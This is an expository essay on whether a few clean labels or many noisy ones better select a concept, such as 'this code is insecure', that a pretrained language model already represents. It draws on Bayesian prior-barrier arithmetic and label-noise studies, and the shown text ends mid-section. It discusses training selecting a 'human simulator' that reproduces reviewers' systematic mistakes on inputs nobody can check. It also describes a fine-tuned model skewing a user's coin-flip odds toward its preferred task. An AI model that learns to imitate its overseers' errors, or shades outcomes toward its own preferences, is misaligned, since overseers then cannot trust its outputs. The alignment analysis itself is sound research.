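# Few clean labels or many noisy ones when training selects a concept a model already has

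## What the question is and when it arises

Developers build a large language model in two main stages. In pretraining, they train a neural network to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents that nobody has marked as right or wrong. In fine-tuning, they train the same network further on a much smaller set of examples chosen to shape its behaviour. Many of these examples pair an input with a label, the output that the developers want for that input. A label can be a class, such as "insecure" for a piece of code, or a demonstration, such as a well-written reply to a user's request.

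Reliable labels cost more than unreliable ones, so a developer with a fixed budget can buy either a few clean labels, which experts have checked carefully enough to match what the developer means, or many noisy ones from cheaper sources such as hurried people or small models. If the labels have to teach the network a distinction it lacks, a handful will rarely be enough. But a pretrained network may already contain the distinction, along with many others. The labels then only have to select which one governs the outputs, and a small, consistent, carefully checked set might do that better than a large noisy one. The choice matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend, because developers also want the right behaviour on inputs that nobody can check.

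### Teaching and selecting

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, give the example of a model that writes complex software. Its developers want to draw out whatever the model has learned about security holes in the code, but expert labels for subtly insecure code would be extremely expensive. They might settle for fine-tuning the model to predict the judgments of ordinary code reviewers.

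On the teaching account, the model starts with no distinction between secure and insecure code and can learn one only from the verdicts. On the selecting account, the model already learned such a distinction in pretraining, from bug reports, patches and security manuals. The distinction is then a latent concept, which is a rule or distinction that the pretrained model represents, whether or not its outputs follow it. Elicitation is fine-tuning or prompting that makes a model use what it already represents. The developers want to elicit the target concept, "this code is insecure". But training could instead elicit other latent concepts that fit most of the same verdicts, such as "this code looks sloppy" or "a reviewer would flag this". The second of these is an instance of what alignment researchers call the human simulator.

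A network turns each input into long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers usually say that the network represents a concept when a simple function of those numbers, such as a weighted sum, separates the inputs where the concept applies from the rest. A weighted sum used this way is called a linear probe. *Inside-Out* (2025) sets a stricter standard for "hidden knowledge", requiring that some function of the model's internals rank answers more accurately than any function of its outputs.

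A model can represent a security flaw in code and still write it. Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026), in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, gave models pairs of code snippets that differed only in whether a vulnerability was present, and recorded the activations as each model picked one. In the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model, the secure and insecure choices separated clearly along a single direction. The same direction tracked flaws while the model was writing code, yet the model wrote the insecure code anyway. A probe alone cannot show that a network uses the information the probe finds, so the researchers also added the security direction to the activations. This changed a database query that pasted in raw user input into one that handled the input safely. In two general-purpose models, the directions for "secure" and "functionally correct"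 were almost perpendicular, so reviewers' verdicts could select one without the other.

A probe on a model's activations can detect a concept that the model doesn't reliably report when asked. In *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025), three code models judged whether snippets were vulnerable with accuracies of 51%, 49% and 40%, while probes on their activations reached 66%, 68% and 75%. The probes had to be trained on labelled code, and even the best one was wrong a quarter of the time.

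In some of these cases, the "hidden knowledge" is already present in the model's own answer scores. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a small model whether 1,200 conclusions, half of them valid, followed from their premises. The model answered yes every time and so scored 50%, although a probe could rank valid conclusions above invalid ones almost perfectly. The difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" ranked them nearly as well, but it always fell on the "yes" side of the cut-off. Moving the cut-off raised accuracy to 81%, and putting four worked examples in the prompt raised it to 82%, mostly by the same shift. A few examples can therefore raise accuracy by recalibrating the model's answers, without changing which concept it applies. On a harder task, tracking long paths across a grid, neither the probe nor the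 scores did much better than chance, so there was little for examples to elicit.

### What "clean" can mean

People call a dataset clean when its labels are accurate, consistent, or in agreement with the target concept on the cases that matter. In practice, a dataset can have one of these properties and lack another. Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023), in *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, measured the first two in four collections of code. For accuracy, they examined 70 functions labelled vulnerable in each collection and judged whether the code was related to the reported flaw. For consistency, they counted the entries that had no exact copy with the opposite label.

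| Dataset | Where the labels come from | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | Patches linked from a public vulnerability database | 0.543 | 0.999 |
| Devign | Developers' fixes, filtered by hand | 0.800 | 0.991 |
| D2A | Warnings from an automatic code analyser | 0.286 | 0.531 |
| Juliet | Programs generated from known flaw patterns | 1.000 | 0.750 |

Big-Vul's labels are almost perfectly consistent, but nearly half of its sampled "vulnerable" labels are wrong. The dataset labels every function that a security patch changed as vulnerable, but patches also tidy up neighbouring code, and some of the links led to the wrong patch. Juliet's sampled labels were all correct, but its labels are less consistent because identical copies of some helper functions appear in both the vulnerable and the safe sections. These functions are dangerous only when other code passes them particular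 values.

Careful checking cannot correct a label if the example omits information the checker needs. Yadav and Wilson (2025), in *R+R*, examined a widely used dataset for repairing vulnerabilities, focusing on the ten most dangerous classes of flaw. They found that 56% of the samples had incorrect labels, 44% were incomplete, and only 31% were both accurate and complete.

The damage a wrong label does depends on where it came from. Random errors, such as a reviewer clicking the wrong button, cannot be predicted from the code, but systematic errors follow a pattern that a model could learn. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) shows how such a pattern arises. In its experiment, 150 participants, most of them experienced developers, reviewed code with two planted flaws, an error message that leaked sensitive information and an outdated cryptographic algorithm. Participants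 told to look for security problems were eight times as likely to detect the flaws as those given no special instruction. Adding a security checklist brought no significant further gain. If labels came from ordinary reviews, the misses would therefore cluster on code that works but is unsafe. More reviewers with the same instructions would mostly make the same mistakes.

Croft and colleagues' results suggest that models do learn patterned errors. They tested models on the functions they had checked by hand, all of which were originally labelled "vulnerable". When they corrected the labels, precision (the share of flagged functions that are truly vulnerable) fell by 29% for Devign, 50% for Big-Vul and 80% for D2A. Those falls are slightly larger than the share of wrong labels in each sample, so the models evidently flagged the mislabelled functions at least as readily as the vulnerable ones.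 With 70 functions per dataset, though, the small differences may be due to chance.

Two careful people can also disagree about a label without either making a mistake. The raters in the same study could not always say whether a function that calls vulnerable code should itself count as vulnerable. A convention can settle such cases and make the labels consistent, but the developers might have chosen a different one.

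Agreement on the cases that matter needs to be measured separately from overall accuracy, as an invented example shows. Suppose reviewers label 1,000 code snippets. In 980 of them anyone can see whether the code is secure, and the other 20 contain a subtle flaw that reviewers always miss. The reviewers' labels are 98% accurate and perfectly consistent, but they are wrong on every snippet where "insecure" and "a reviewer would flag this" give different answers. If one in ten correct labels for the same snippets were flipped at random instead, accuracy would drop to 90%, but about 18 of the 20 subtle cases would keep the right label. The reviewers' labels look better for fitting inputs like the training data, but the randomly flipped labels may be better for selecting the target concept on inputs nobody can check.

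### Alignment as a data quality problem

Jacob Hilton, an alignment researcher, argues that developers have solved "outer alignment", the problem of giving training the right objective, if the training data correctly favours aligned behaviour over unaligned behaviour. Errors that favour an unaligned model bring the problem back. Researchers tend to worry about errors that arise because a task is too hard for people to judge, and Hilton agrees that these are especially dangerous because they reward deceiving the judges and get worse as models improve. He adds that more mundane errors could also be catastrophic. A method that is perfect on paper would still fail if the people carrying it out labelled the data badly.

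How developers can reduce mundane errors depends on how much data alignment needs. If it needs a lot, they must delegate the labelling, which means choosing and training labellers, writing instructions, checking samples of the work and guarding against people who insert errors on purpose. Google already evaluates its search results this way, with thousands of professional raters who follow a handbook of about 200 pages. If alignment needs only a little data, specialists can debate every example, and developers might even consult the public on each one. Hilton expects that developers may in practice collect some data of each kind, so he asks how likely alignment is for a given curve of quality against quantity.

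He left the answer open. A little data might be enough, because larger pretrained models learn from fewer examples, and an instruction such as "be intent aligned" contains very little information for a model that already represents what it means. More might be needed because reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, has been very inefficient with data. Future models will also do harder and more specialised work, and specifying the right behaviour there may take more information. Developers may also trust direct supervision of particular tasks more than a brief instruction.

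Commenters on Hilton's essay raised two objections. The first was that perfect data is unobtainable. Flawless labels covering exactly the situations a model will meet might make it as aligned as a person in those situations, but a real solution has to work with data people can get. The second was that data does not determine how a model generalizes to inputs outside the training set. Many models fit any given dataset equally well, and some of them behave badly on other inputs. Hilton replied that practical alignment proposals all need sufficiently good data, but granted that good data does not guarantee robustness.

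The objection about generalization is the more serious one for anyone relying on a few clean labels, because a small dataset leaves open more ways to generalize. If training selects a concept the model already has, that partly answers the objection, since pretraining may have narrowed the possibilities to a short list. But the target concept may not rank high on that list. *Overcoming Prior Barriers* (2026) emphasizes that pretraining supports some concepts much more strongly than others.

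### Why fine-tuning may mostly select, and what would count against it

The idea that strong models need their existing knowledge elicited more than they need teaching was central to OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), which announced experiments where small models supervised larger ones. Mallen and Belrose give the main argument for it. They often saw a model train on a few dozen or a few hundred question-answer pairs and then answer new, semantically unrelated questions with nontrivial accuracy, even though the training pairs could not have contained those answers. They argue the best explanation is that pretraining had already put an approximate map from questions to correct answers into the weights, and fine-tuning connected it to the output. The superficial alignment hypothesis extends the idea from answering questions to an assistant's general conduct.

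One example can rule out many possible rules at once. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out that "What is 2 + 2?" has several correct replies, including "4" and "a simple addition problem". A model that can give either may need only one example to learn which kind of reply the task calls for.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, tested selection under controlled conditions. They invented an arithmetic with scrambled symbols and taught one version of a small model to solve its problems by working forward through the steps, another by working backward from the result, and a third by using either method at random. All three reached about 80% on short problems. The researchers then trained each version on longer problems with reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct final answers.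 The version with both methods learned to choose the one that suited each problem and reached at least 95%. The forward-only version stalled near 60% and the backward-only version near 50%, and none of the three developed a new method. The experiment, which used rewards instead of a labelled dataset, is good evidence that training can select among existing methods. It provides no evidence that pretraining supplies the right methods, because the researchers taught them to the model themselves.

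A rise in accuracy cannot by itself distinguish selecting from teaching, as Donoway and colleagues stress, because a latent ability and a missing one can produce the same score before training. They propose measuring how much generalizable information the training examples put into the model:

EDL = Σᵢ [ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − L_test(θ*)]

Here ℓ is the model's loss on example i just before training on it (how badly it predicted the label), and L_test is the finished model's average loss on fresh examples. The excess description length is the sum of ℓ − L_test over the training examples. Random labels give a value near zero, since nothing learned from them helps on new cases. When training teaches a skill, the contribution per example should rise for a while, because a model may need to see many separate parts of the skill before any of them generalizes. The derivation assumes simplified models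 of learning, and early examples can be misleading because they may teach only the format of an answer.

It would count against selection in the code reviewer's model if the gains stopped at the types of flaw that the labels cover, if each new batch of labels added more than the last, or if no reading of the pretrained model's activations or answer scores beat chance before fine-tuning. Even if the model passed all these tests, we wouldn't know which latent concept the labels had selected. Mallen and Belrose used standard benchmarks that are well represented in pretraining text, and they say it is unclear how closely these resemble problems that challenge human experts.

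Fine-tuning on labels is not automatically elicitation. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) describes elicitation as reweighting behaviours that the pretrained model can already produce within a realistic number of attempts. Demonstrations written by a stronger model can include behaviours outside that range. Training on behaviours to which the pretrained model gives almost no probability does not fit this description, because there is almost nothing to reweight.

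The selection view is therefore an assumption to test for each task. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) distinguishes tasks where a model already produces whole solutions some of the time, tasks where it has the component skills but cannot combine them, and tasks where it lacks the skills themselves. In experiments on three small models, some that performed every component reliably still failed to improve under reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution that could be rewarded. A modest amount of training on combined solutions made large gains possible. Security tasks could divide similarly. A model may well have a latent concept of database queries that include unchecked user input, which are common in public tutorials, but no concept of a flaw specific to one company's private protocol.

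## How labelled examples choose between concepts

When a pretrained model already has the target concept, fine-tuning only has to favour it over the alternatives. Researchers often describe this as a Bayesian update, which revises the probabilities of rival hypotheses as evidence comes in. Here the hypotheses are latent concepts and the evidence is the labels. Each concept starts with some prior support, which is how strongly pretraining favours it. Each label then shifts support to the concepts that predicted it from those that predicted something else.

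The account began as an explanation of how models learn from prompts. A model can often continue the pattern in a few worked examples without any change to its weights. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) treats the examples as evidence about which concept produced them. It proves that if this concept is distinct enough from all the others, the other concepts' influence on the model's predictions shrinks to nothing as examples accumulate. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (2023) adds an upper limit on how many examples this takes. The limit rises as the concepts become harder to tell apart, and it still holds when some of the labels are randomly flipped. *Overcoming Prior Barriers* applies the account to fine-tuning, which does change the weights.

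### Prior support and evidence

In the code reviewer example, the human simulator ("a reviewer would flag this") is a competing concept, which means it fits most of the same labels as the target concept ("this code is insecure"). Labels for snippets where both concepts give the same label do nothing to separate them. A distinguishing example is a snippet for which they give different labels.

Bayes' rule is easiest to follow in terms of odds, which here means the support for the target divided by the support for its competitor. Each label multiplies the odds by some factor, so on a logarithmic scale the labels simply add up:

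ln(odds after) = ln(odds before) + Σᵢ ln[P(yᵢ | xᵢ, target) / P(yᵢ | xᵢ, competitor)]

Each term in the sum compares, in nats, how probable the label yᵢ is for the input xᵢ under the two concepts. One nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and 6.9 nats multiply them by 1,000.

The target may start at a disadvantage, which *Overcoming Prior Barriers* calls the prior barrier:

B = max ln[π(competitor) / π(target)]

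Here π is prior support, and the maximum covers every concept that differs from the target by more than a chosen distance. Concepts closer than that make nearly the same predictions, so it matters little which of them training selects. B therefore measures the target's disadvantage against its best-supported competitor. If pretraining gives the human simulator 1,000 times as much support as the target, B is 6.9 nats. B is zero if the target has as much support as its competitor, and negative if it has more.

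The second quantity is the distinguishing evidence, ε, which is the average number of nats that one labelled example adds in favour of the target over the competitor hardest to separate from it. It depends on which inputs the developers choose to label. If a competitor gives the same labels as the target on all of those inputs, ε is zero and no amount of such data can separate the two.

The paper proves that, with enough examples, the share of support left on competing concepts is very likely to be no more than

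(1/m) × exp(B − nε/8)

where n is the number of examples and m is the prior support in the immediate neighbourhood of the target, relative to the support at the target itself. To bring the competitors' share down to some small value δ, developers need about

n ≥ (8/ε) × (B + ln(1/(mδ)))

The barrier is fixed, while the evidence grows with every example, so the number of examples needed rises with B and falls as ε rises. Because B is a logarithm, it grows slowly as the odds against the target lengthen. Moving from 1,000 to 1 to a million to 1 only doubles it. Weakening the evidence has a larger effect, because halving ε at least doubles the number of examples needed, whatever the barrier. The theorem also sets a separate minimum on n to allow for unlucky samples, which quadruples when ε halves.

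The proof assumes that every label is an independent draw from the target concept's own predictions. Those predictions can be probabilities, so the proof allows random errors, but not labellers whose mistakes follow a pattern. The paper's experiments use estimates of the barrier to pick 5,000 or 10,000 training examples from a pool of about 300,000, and don't test the bound. With 5,000 examples picked by this method, the model Mistral-7B averaged 51.5 across five benchmarks. The best of seven other selection methods reached 50.6, random selection 49.3, and the model without fine-tuning 26.9. With 10,000 examples, a second model scored 65.6 under both the new method and random selection. Most of the improvement evidently came from fine-tuning on almost any part of the pool.

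### Two concepts and random errors

Suppose there are only two concepts, which give different labels on a share d of inputs. The labels follow the target concept except for random errors at a rate e, and the learner allows for errors at that rate. Where the concepts agree, a label adds nothing. On a distinguishing example, a correct label has probability 1 − e under the target and e under its competitor, so it adds ln((1 − e)/e) nats. A wrong label subtracts the same amount. Since a share 1 − e of the labels are correct and a share e are wrong, the average gain on a distinguishing example is (1 − 2e) times that amount. Over all inputs, the evidence per label is

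ε = d(1 − 2e) ln((1 − e)/e)

The table applies this formula with d = 0.1 and prior odds of 1,000 to 1 against the target.

| Random error rate | Average evidence per label, in nats | Labels that cancel the barrier | Labels that cancel it if all are distinguishing examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.265 | about 26 | about 3 |
| 20% | 0.083 | about 83 | about 8 |
| 40% | 0.008 | about 852 | about 85 |

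Random errors increase the number of labels needed, but they don't change which concept training selects as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. Cutting the error rate from 20% to 5% reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of three, while labelling only examples on which the concepts disagree reduces it by a factor of ten.

These figures are only break-even points, where the two concepts have equal support. At a 5% error rate, it takes about 37 labels on average to make the target 95% probable. A random set of 26 labels contains two or three distinguishing examples on average, but has a 6% chance of containing none. The theorem in *Overcoming Prior Barriers* covers the worst case, so it would require about 3,000 labels here for 95% confidence. It is more useful for identifying which quantities matter than for predicting how many labels a project will need.

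### When the errors follow a pattern

Now suppose the reviewers label 10,000 snippets, including 200 distinguishing examples with a subtle flaw that a typical reviewer would miss. They catch the flaw in 60 of these and miss it in 140, and they label everything else correctly. The dataset is 98.6% accurate, but the only labels that bear on the choice between the two concepts favour the human simulator by 140 to 60. If the learner assumes a 5% rate of random error, each of these labels shifts the log odds by ln 19, or 2.94 nats. The surplus of 80 wrong labels therefore favours the wrong concept by about 236 nats, far more than a prior barrier of 6.9. Assuming a higher error rate would shrink this total, but it would still favour the wrong concept.

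Ordinary accuracy tests would not expose the problem. On fresh labels from the same reviewers, a model that applies the human simulator would match about 99.4%, while a model that applies the target concept would match only 98.6%. Even against perfectly correct labels, the human simulator would score 98%. Donoway and colleagues make the general point that structure found only on rare inputs adds little to average performance. The choice of concept affects two in a hundred snippets like those in the training data, but it could affect far more of the inputs that nobody can check, if subtle flaws are common there.

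Suppose the developers can pay experts for 100 more labels, all of them correct. If the experts label only distinguishing examples, they add about 294 nats in favour of the target, enough to outweigh both the reviewers' labels and the prior barrier. If they label 100 snippets drawn at random, only about two will be distinguishing examples, and the labels will add about 6 nats. At that rate, the experts would have to check some 4,000 snippets just to cancel the reviewers' mistakes. The choice of which snippets to label therefore matters as much as the accuracy of the labels.

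Correcting an existing label shifts the evidence twice as much as adding a new correct one, because it removes a label that supports the wrong concept and adds one that supports the right concept. Correcting 40 of the 140 mistakes would leave the evidence evenly balanced.

Distinguishing examples are hard to find because the reviewers' own labels don't show where reviewers go wrong. Developers can sometimes create them instead. If they plant a flaw in working code, as Braz and colleagues did to test reviewers, they know the correct label without anyone spotting the flaw. This works only for flaws that somebody knows how to plant.

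### A few distinguishing examples among thousands

A small number of distinguishing examples can change which rule a real model follows. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa, an early language model, to sort sentences into two classes. In each of 20 tasks, the training labels fitted both a grammatical rule, such as whether the main verb ended in "-ing", and a superficial one, such as whether the sentence contained the word "the". The researchers then tested the models on sentences for which the two rules gave different answers. In some runs they also replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with distinguishing examples labelled by the grammatical rule.

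With fully ambiguous training data, models pretrained on a billion words mostly followed the superficial rule. They switched to the grammatical rule when between 0.1% and 0.3% of the examples were distinguishing (roughly 10 to 30 sentences in 10,000). Models pretrained on 10 million or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%, and those pretrained on a million words never completed the switch. The public version of RoBERTa, pretrained on about 30 billion words, often chose the grammatical rule without any distinguishing examples. RoBERTa needed only 10 distinguishing examples in a task where models were especially likely to follow the superficial rule, which was whether the sentence was capitalized like a title.

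In separate tests where the labels fitted only one rule, most of the models could learn either kind of rule. They therefore represented both features well enough to use them, and extra pretraining mainly changed which one they favoured. Finding a concept with a probe does not show whether the model favours it over another.

A later result also points to prior support and evidence. According to *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), Lovering and colleagues found in 2021 that two things predict a feature's influence on a fine-tuned model's decisions: how easily the feature can be extracted from the model after pretraining, and the evidence for it in the fine-tuning data.

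### Unlimited weak labels

Labels with systematic errors become more harmful as they accumulate, because the evidence for the wrong concept keeps growing while the target's prior support stays fixed. If pretraining had favoured the target by a million to one, labels with the reviewers' pattern of mistakes would cancel that advantage after about 590 examples.

In 2025, the alignment researcher Abram Demski made a more general version of this argument about weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor's labels and becomes more accurate than the supervisor. Demski compares the strong model to a student with a textbook full of typos. If the student considers only grammatical sentences, the typos fit none of the student's hypotheses, and the student learns roughly what a corrected book would have taught. But a strong enough student could also learn to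 predict the typos. Once a model has a concept that reproduces its supervisor's labels, mistakes included, training on unlimited labels from that supervisor will select that concept.

A strong model won't necessarily have such a concept. Demski imagines a weak model that gives equal probability to two hypotheses, "this coin always lands heads" and "this coin always lands tails". If developers sample its predictions one flip at a time, the results look like a fair coin's. A stronger model might contain both hypotheses but none for a fair coin, so it couldn't reproduce the data. Perfect imitation may therefore require a much stronger model, just as emulating an old games console takes far more computing power than the console had. Demski expects weak-to-strong generalization to work across moderate gaps in strength but fail across sufficiently large ones.

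Demski's proposed remedy has two parts. The first treats each weak label as limited evidence, for example by doubling the odds of whatever it supports, instead of ruling out everything that contradicts it. On its own, this only delays the imitation, because enough limited evidence still adds up to certainty. The second part therefore bounds the total influence of the weak labels by making each one count for less than the last. If every label counted 1% less than the one before, a million labels would have no more influence than 100 at full strength. Demski says the formal details are unfinished, and he sees no reason for the proposal to make superhuman performance more likely or to help on inputs unlike the training data.

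Statisticians had already worked out one form of bounded influence for data that depart slightly from their assumptions. Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, give the example of a laboratory experiment that should succeed half the time, but whose recorded success rate is 51% because of small errors. In a small sample the difference is invisible. In a large enough one, standard Bayesian analysis becomes almost certain that the true rate is not one half. Their method raises the probability of the data under each hypothesis to the power

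ζ = 1/(1 + n/α)

where n is the number of observations and α is a cap chosen in advance. When n is much smaller than α, the data count almost fully. When n is much larger, all the data together count as only about α observations. With α set at 1,250, to tolerate errors of about two percentage points, the analysis continued to favour a rate of one half however much data arrived. It still rejected that rate when the recorded figure was 56%.

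Applied to the code reviewers with a cap of 100, this method would reduce their 236 nats to about 2.3, and no number of further reviews could raise the total above 2.4. A single correct expert label on a distinguishing example would then outweigh all the reviewers. But the cap also limits how much the model can learn from the reviewers' correct labels, and Miller and Dunson acknowledge that the method leaves too much uncertainty when the data are better than expected. To choose a sensible cap, developers need some idea of how wrong the weak labels are, which they can't get from those labels alone. The capped evidence also still favours the wrong concept, so clean labels or prior support must favour the target.

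### How closely networks follow the account

The Bayesian account makes accurate predictions about learning from prompts. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 examples of answers that fitted an unusual persona, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. They also shifted the model's activations towards or away from the persona, which in their account changes the prior support for it. They modelled the log-odds of a persona-matching answer as the sum of a starting value, a term for the shift and a term for the examples. The fitted model's predictions for shift sizes it had not been fitted to correlated at 0.98 with Llama's behaviour. It also predicted how many examples would make the persona the more likely source of an answer.

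However, evidence grew more slowly than Bayes' rule requires. With N examples, it grew in proportion to N^(1−α), where α is a positive number that the researchers estimated from the data (unrelated to Miller and Dunson's cap). Later examples therefore counted for less than earlier ones. If α were 0.5, for instance, overcoming a barrier twice as large would take four times as many examples. All the examples in a prompt supported the same persona, so the experiments did not show how a model weighs conflicting labels.

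There is less evidence about training that changes the weights. Li and Liu show that one common form of reinforcement learning has an ideal solution with the same additive structure. This form rewards good responses but penalizes departures from the pretrained model. For two responses a and b,

ln[q(a)/q(b)] = ln[p₀(a)/p₀(b)] + [R(a) − R(b)]/β

where p₀ is a response's probability before training, q its probability afterwards, R its reward, and β the strength of the penalty. A rare response overtakes a common one once its reward advantage, divided by β, exceeds its initial disadvantage. The formula describes the best possible solution, which actual training may not reach.

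Networks learn by gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps to reduce the error on the training examples, without calculating the odds of one concept against another. The RoBERTa results suggest that it can learn much less from each example than an ideal Bayesian learner would. If each distinguishing example had been worth 2.94 nats, a model that needed more than 10 of them must have started with odds of over six trillion to one against the grammatical rule, which seems the less likely explanation.

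Prior support may also depend on more than what a model learned in pretraining. In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) worked out which solution gradient descent finds in a very simple network that multiplies each input feature by two weights in turn. They pretrained the network on one task and fine-tuned it on another that could share some of the same features. The solution depended on the data, the size of the weights before pretraining, and how that size differed between the two layers. Depending on the starting weights, the network either reused its pretrained features or reached a solution that pretraining did not affect. The difference between the layers has no effect on which function pretraining produces in these networks, so two of them could give identical outputs after pretraining and still generalize differently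 from the same fine-tuning examples. The same settings also affected generalization in image classifiers and in small transformers trained on modular arithmetic, but the researchers did not test large language models.

The theory also assumes that training continues until the network reproduces every label. A network trained that far has to fit even a wrong label, either by memorizing the example or by adopting a rule that predicts the label, whereas a Bayesian learner can treat it as noise.

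More than one concept may influence a model's output. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) distinguishes averaging over concepts, where each influences the output in proportion to its support, from selecting the best-supported concept and ignoring the rest. If the target concept had three times the support of its only competitor, a model that averages would give the competitor's answer about a quarter of the time on examples where the two disagree, while a model that selects would never give it.

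A network could also apply different concepts to different inputs, which would be a serious problem for the plan to add 100 expert labels. If the experts' snippets look different from the reviewers', perhaps because they contain planted flaws, the network could learn a hybrid rule that applies the target concept to snippets that look like the experts' and the human simulator to all others. This rule fits the experts' labels as well as the target concept does, and it fits the reviewers' labels better, by the same 236 nats as before. Adding more expert labels of the same kind would not reduce that lead. To rule out the hybrid, developers would have to make the two sets of snippets indistinguishable, correct the reviewers' mistakes, or reduce the weight of the reviewers' labels.

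Finally, a network can learn a concept it did not have, whereas under Bayes' rule a hypothesis that starts with zero probability stays at zero whatever the evidence. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) judge the view that fine-tuning only reweights a pretrained model's existing hypotheses to be somewhat too strong. They cite research in which small models trained on difficult chess puzzles appeared to learn to solve them from scratch, although other work found that models struggle to learn new encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining data.

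Marks and colleagues also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to decide between a task the model tends to choose and one it tends to avoid. Across 50 versions of the message, Sonnet 4.5 gave a much higher probability to the outcome that led to the preferred task, while the pretrained model it was fine-tuned from typically stayed near 50%. This result is hard to explain as reweighting, because evidence about what an assistant is like should not change the odds of a coin the user flips.

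## Random errors and what extra labels can repair

Suppose reviewers make random errors on one snippet in five. Among 100 labels for insecure snippets, about 80 will be correct and 20 wrong, so correct labels will outnumber wrong ones by about 60. Among 10,000 labels, the lead will be about 6,000. The lead varies by chance, but the typical variation grows only with the square root of the number of labels, from about 8 to 80. Extra labels therefore make chance less likely to erase the lead, as long as the errors are independent.

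### The price of random errors

A classical rule from statistics gives the number of extra labels that random errors require. Score each "insecure" label as +1 and each "secure" label as −1. If random errors flip a share e of the labels, the average score for any kind of snippet shrinks to 1 − 2e times its clean value, because each wrong label cancels a correct one. Chance variation in an average falls with the square root of the number of labels. To detect the weaker pattern with the same confidence, a learner needs about

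1/(1 − 2e)²

times as many labels. That is 1.2 times as many at a 5% error rate, 2.8 times at 20%, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%.

When errors are common, the evidence formula for choosing between two concepts scales almost the same way as the classical rule. Raising the error rate from 20% to 40% multiplies the number of labels needed by 9 under the classical rule and by about 10 under the evidence formula. The two differ more at low error rates. The classical rule suits a faint pattern, which would take many labels to detect even if they were all clean. When two concepts give opposite answers, a single label known to be correct is enough to choose between them, so a little noise increases the number of labels needed by a larger factor.

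### How much noise is too much

With two possible labels, the correct one stays the more common until half the labels are wrong. With more classes the limit is higher, because the errors spread out. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved this for K classes when a share α of labels is wrong and every wrong class is equally likely. If p is the probability that a class is the right one for some input, the probability q that the noisy label names that class is

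q = [1 − αK/(K − 1)] × p + α/(K − 1)

As long as α is below (K − 1)/K, the term in square brackets is positive and the class with the highest p also has the highest q. A network that learns the noisy probabilities perfectly and picks the most likely class therefore gives the same answers as one trained on clean labels. With ten classes the limit is 90%, so even if 80% of the labels are wrong, the right class gets 20% of the labels and each wrong class gets about 9%.

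The proof assumes unlimited data, so it doesn't show how many labels a project needs. The limit also depends on how the errors are distributed among the wrong classes. If all the mislabeled examples of one class get the same wrong label, the limit drops to one half, however many classes there are. Priebe and colleagues trained image classifiers on both patterns of noise, and the classifiers stayed accurate until the error rate was close to the limit for each pattern.

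Random errors can also be more common in one class than in the other. Suppose reviewers miss 30% of flaws at random but wrongly flag only 5% of secure code. An older theorem that Priebe and colleagues build on implies that a learner that doesn't know these rates may end up with 2.25 times the lowest achievable error. If the right label is never in doubt, the lowest achievable error is zero, so multiplying it by 2.25 adds no error. The harm therefore falls on borderline cases, where even a perfect learner would sometimes be wrong.

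### A hundred random labels for each clean one

The best-known experiment on massive label noise predates today's language models. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues added randomly labelled images to a set of correctly labelled ones, so the number of correct labels stayed fixed as the noise rose. Most earlier studies had replaced correct labels with wrong ones, which reduced that number.

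On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a network reached 91% accuracy when trained with 100 random labels for every clean one. About 11 of every 101 labels were correct, because some random labels are right by luck. If all 101 had been random, an average of 10.1 would have been correct. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs, a network reached 85% with ten random labels per clean one. Larger networks lost less accuracy, while the simplest one fell to 40% on MNIST at the highest ratio of random to clean labels.

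The researchers attribute the result to how networks train. Each update averages over a batch of examples, 128 in most of these experiments. The random labels' effects on the weights point in different directions and roughly cancel, while the correct labels' effects add up. Larger batches made the networks more robust to noise, and when the researchers simulated an infinitely large batch, extra noise no longer reduced accuracy.

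This robustness takes a lot of data. To reach 90% on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 clean labels when each came with 10 random ones, and about 10,000 when each came with 50. The whole training set, including the random labels, grew from 22,000 to 510,000, or 23-fold. The classical rule predicts nearly the same increase, 21-fold. With α random labels per clean one, the pattern shrinks to 1/(1 + α) of its clean strength, so the total number of labels needed should grow with (1 + α)².

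Rolnick and colleagues also biased the random labels towards particular wrong classes, using 20 noisy labels per clean one. Accuracy barely changed until the most common wrong class was almost as likely as the right one, and then it fell sharply. In all these tests the errors depended at most on an image's true class, not on the image itself, so other researchers dispute what the results imply for human mistakes. Rolnick and colleagues also report that, for a given number of labels, clean ones always gave better results than noisy ones.

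### Random errors in training language models

Recent work on language models has studied random errors in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a program checks each answer the model writes and gives a reward of 1 or 0, so a wrong verdict acts like a wrong label. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such errors. If they are random, the training signal shrinks by the factor

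J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected)

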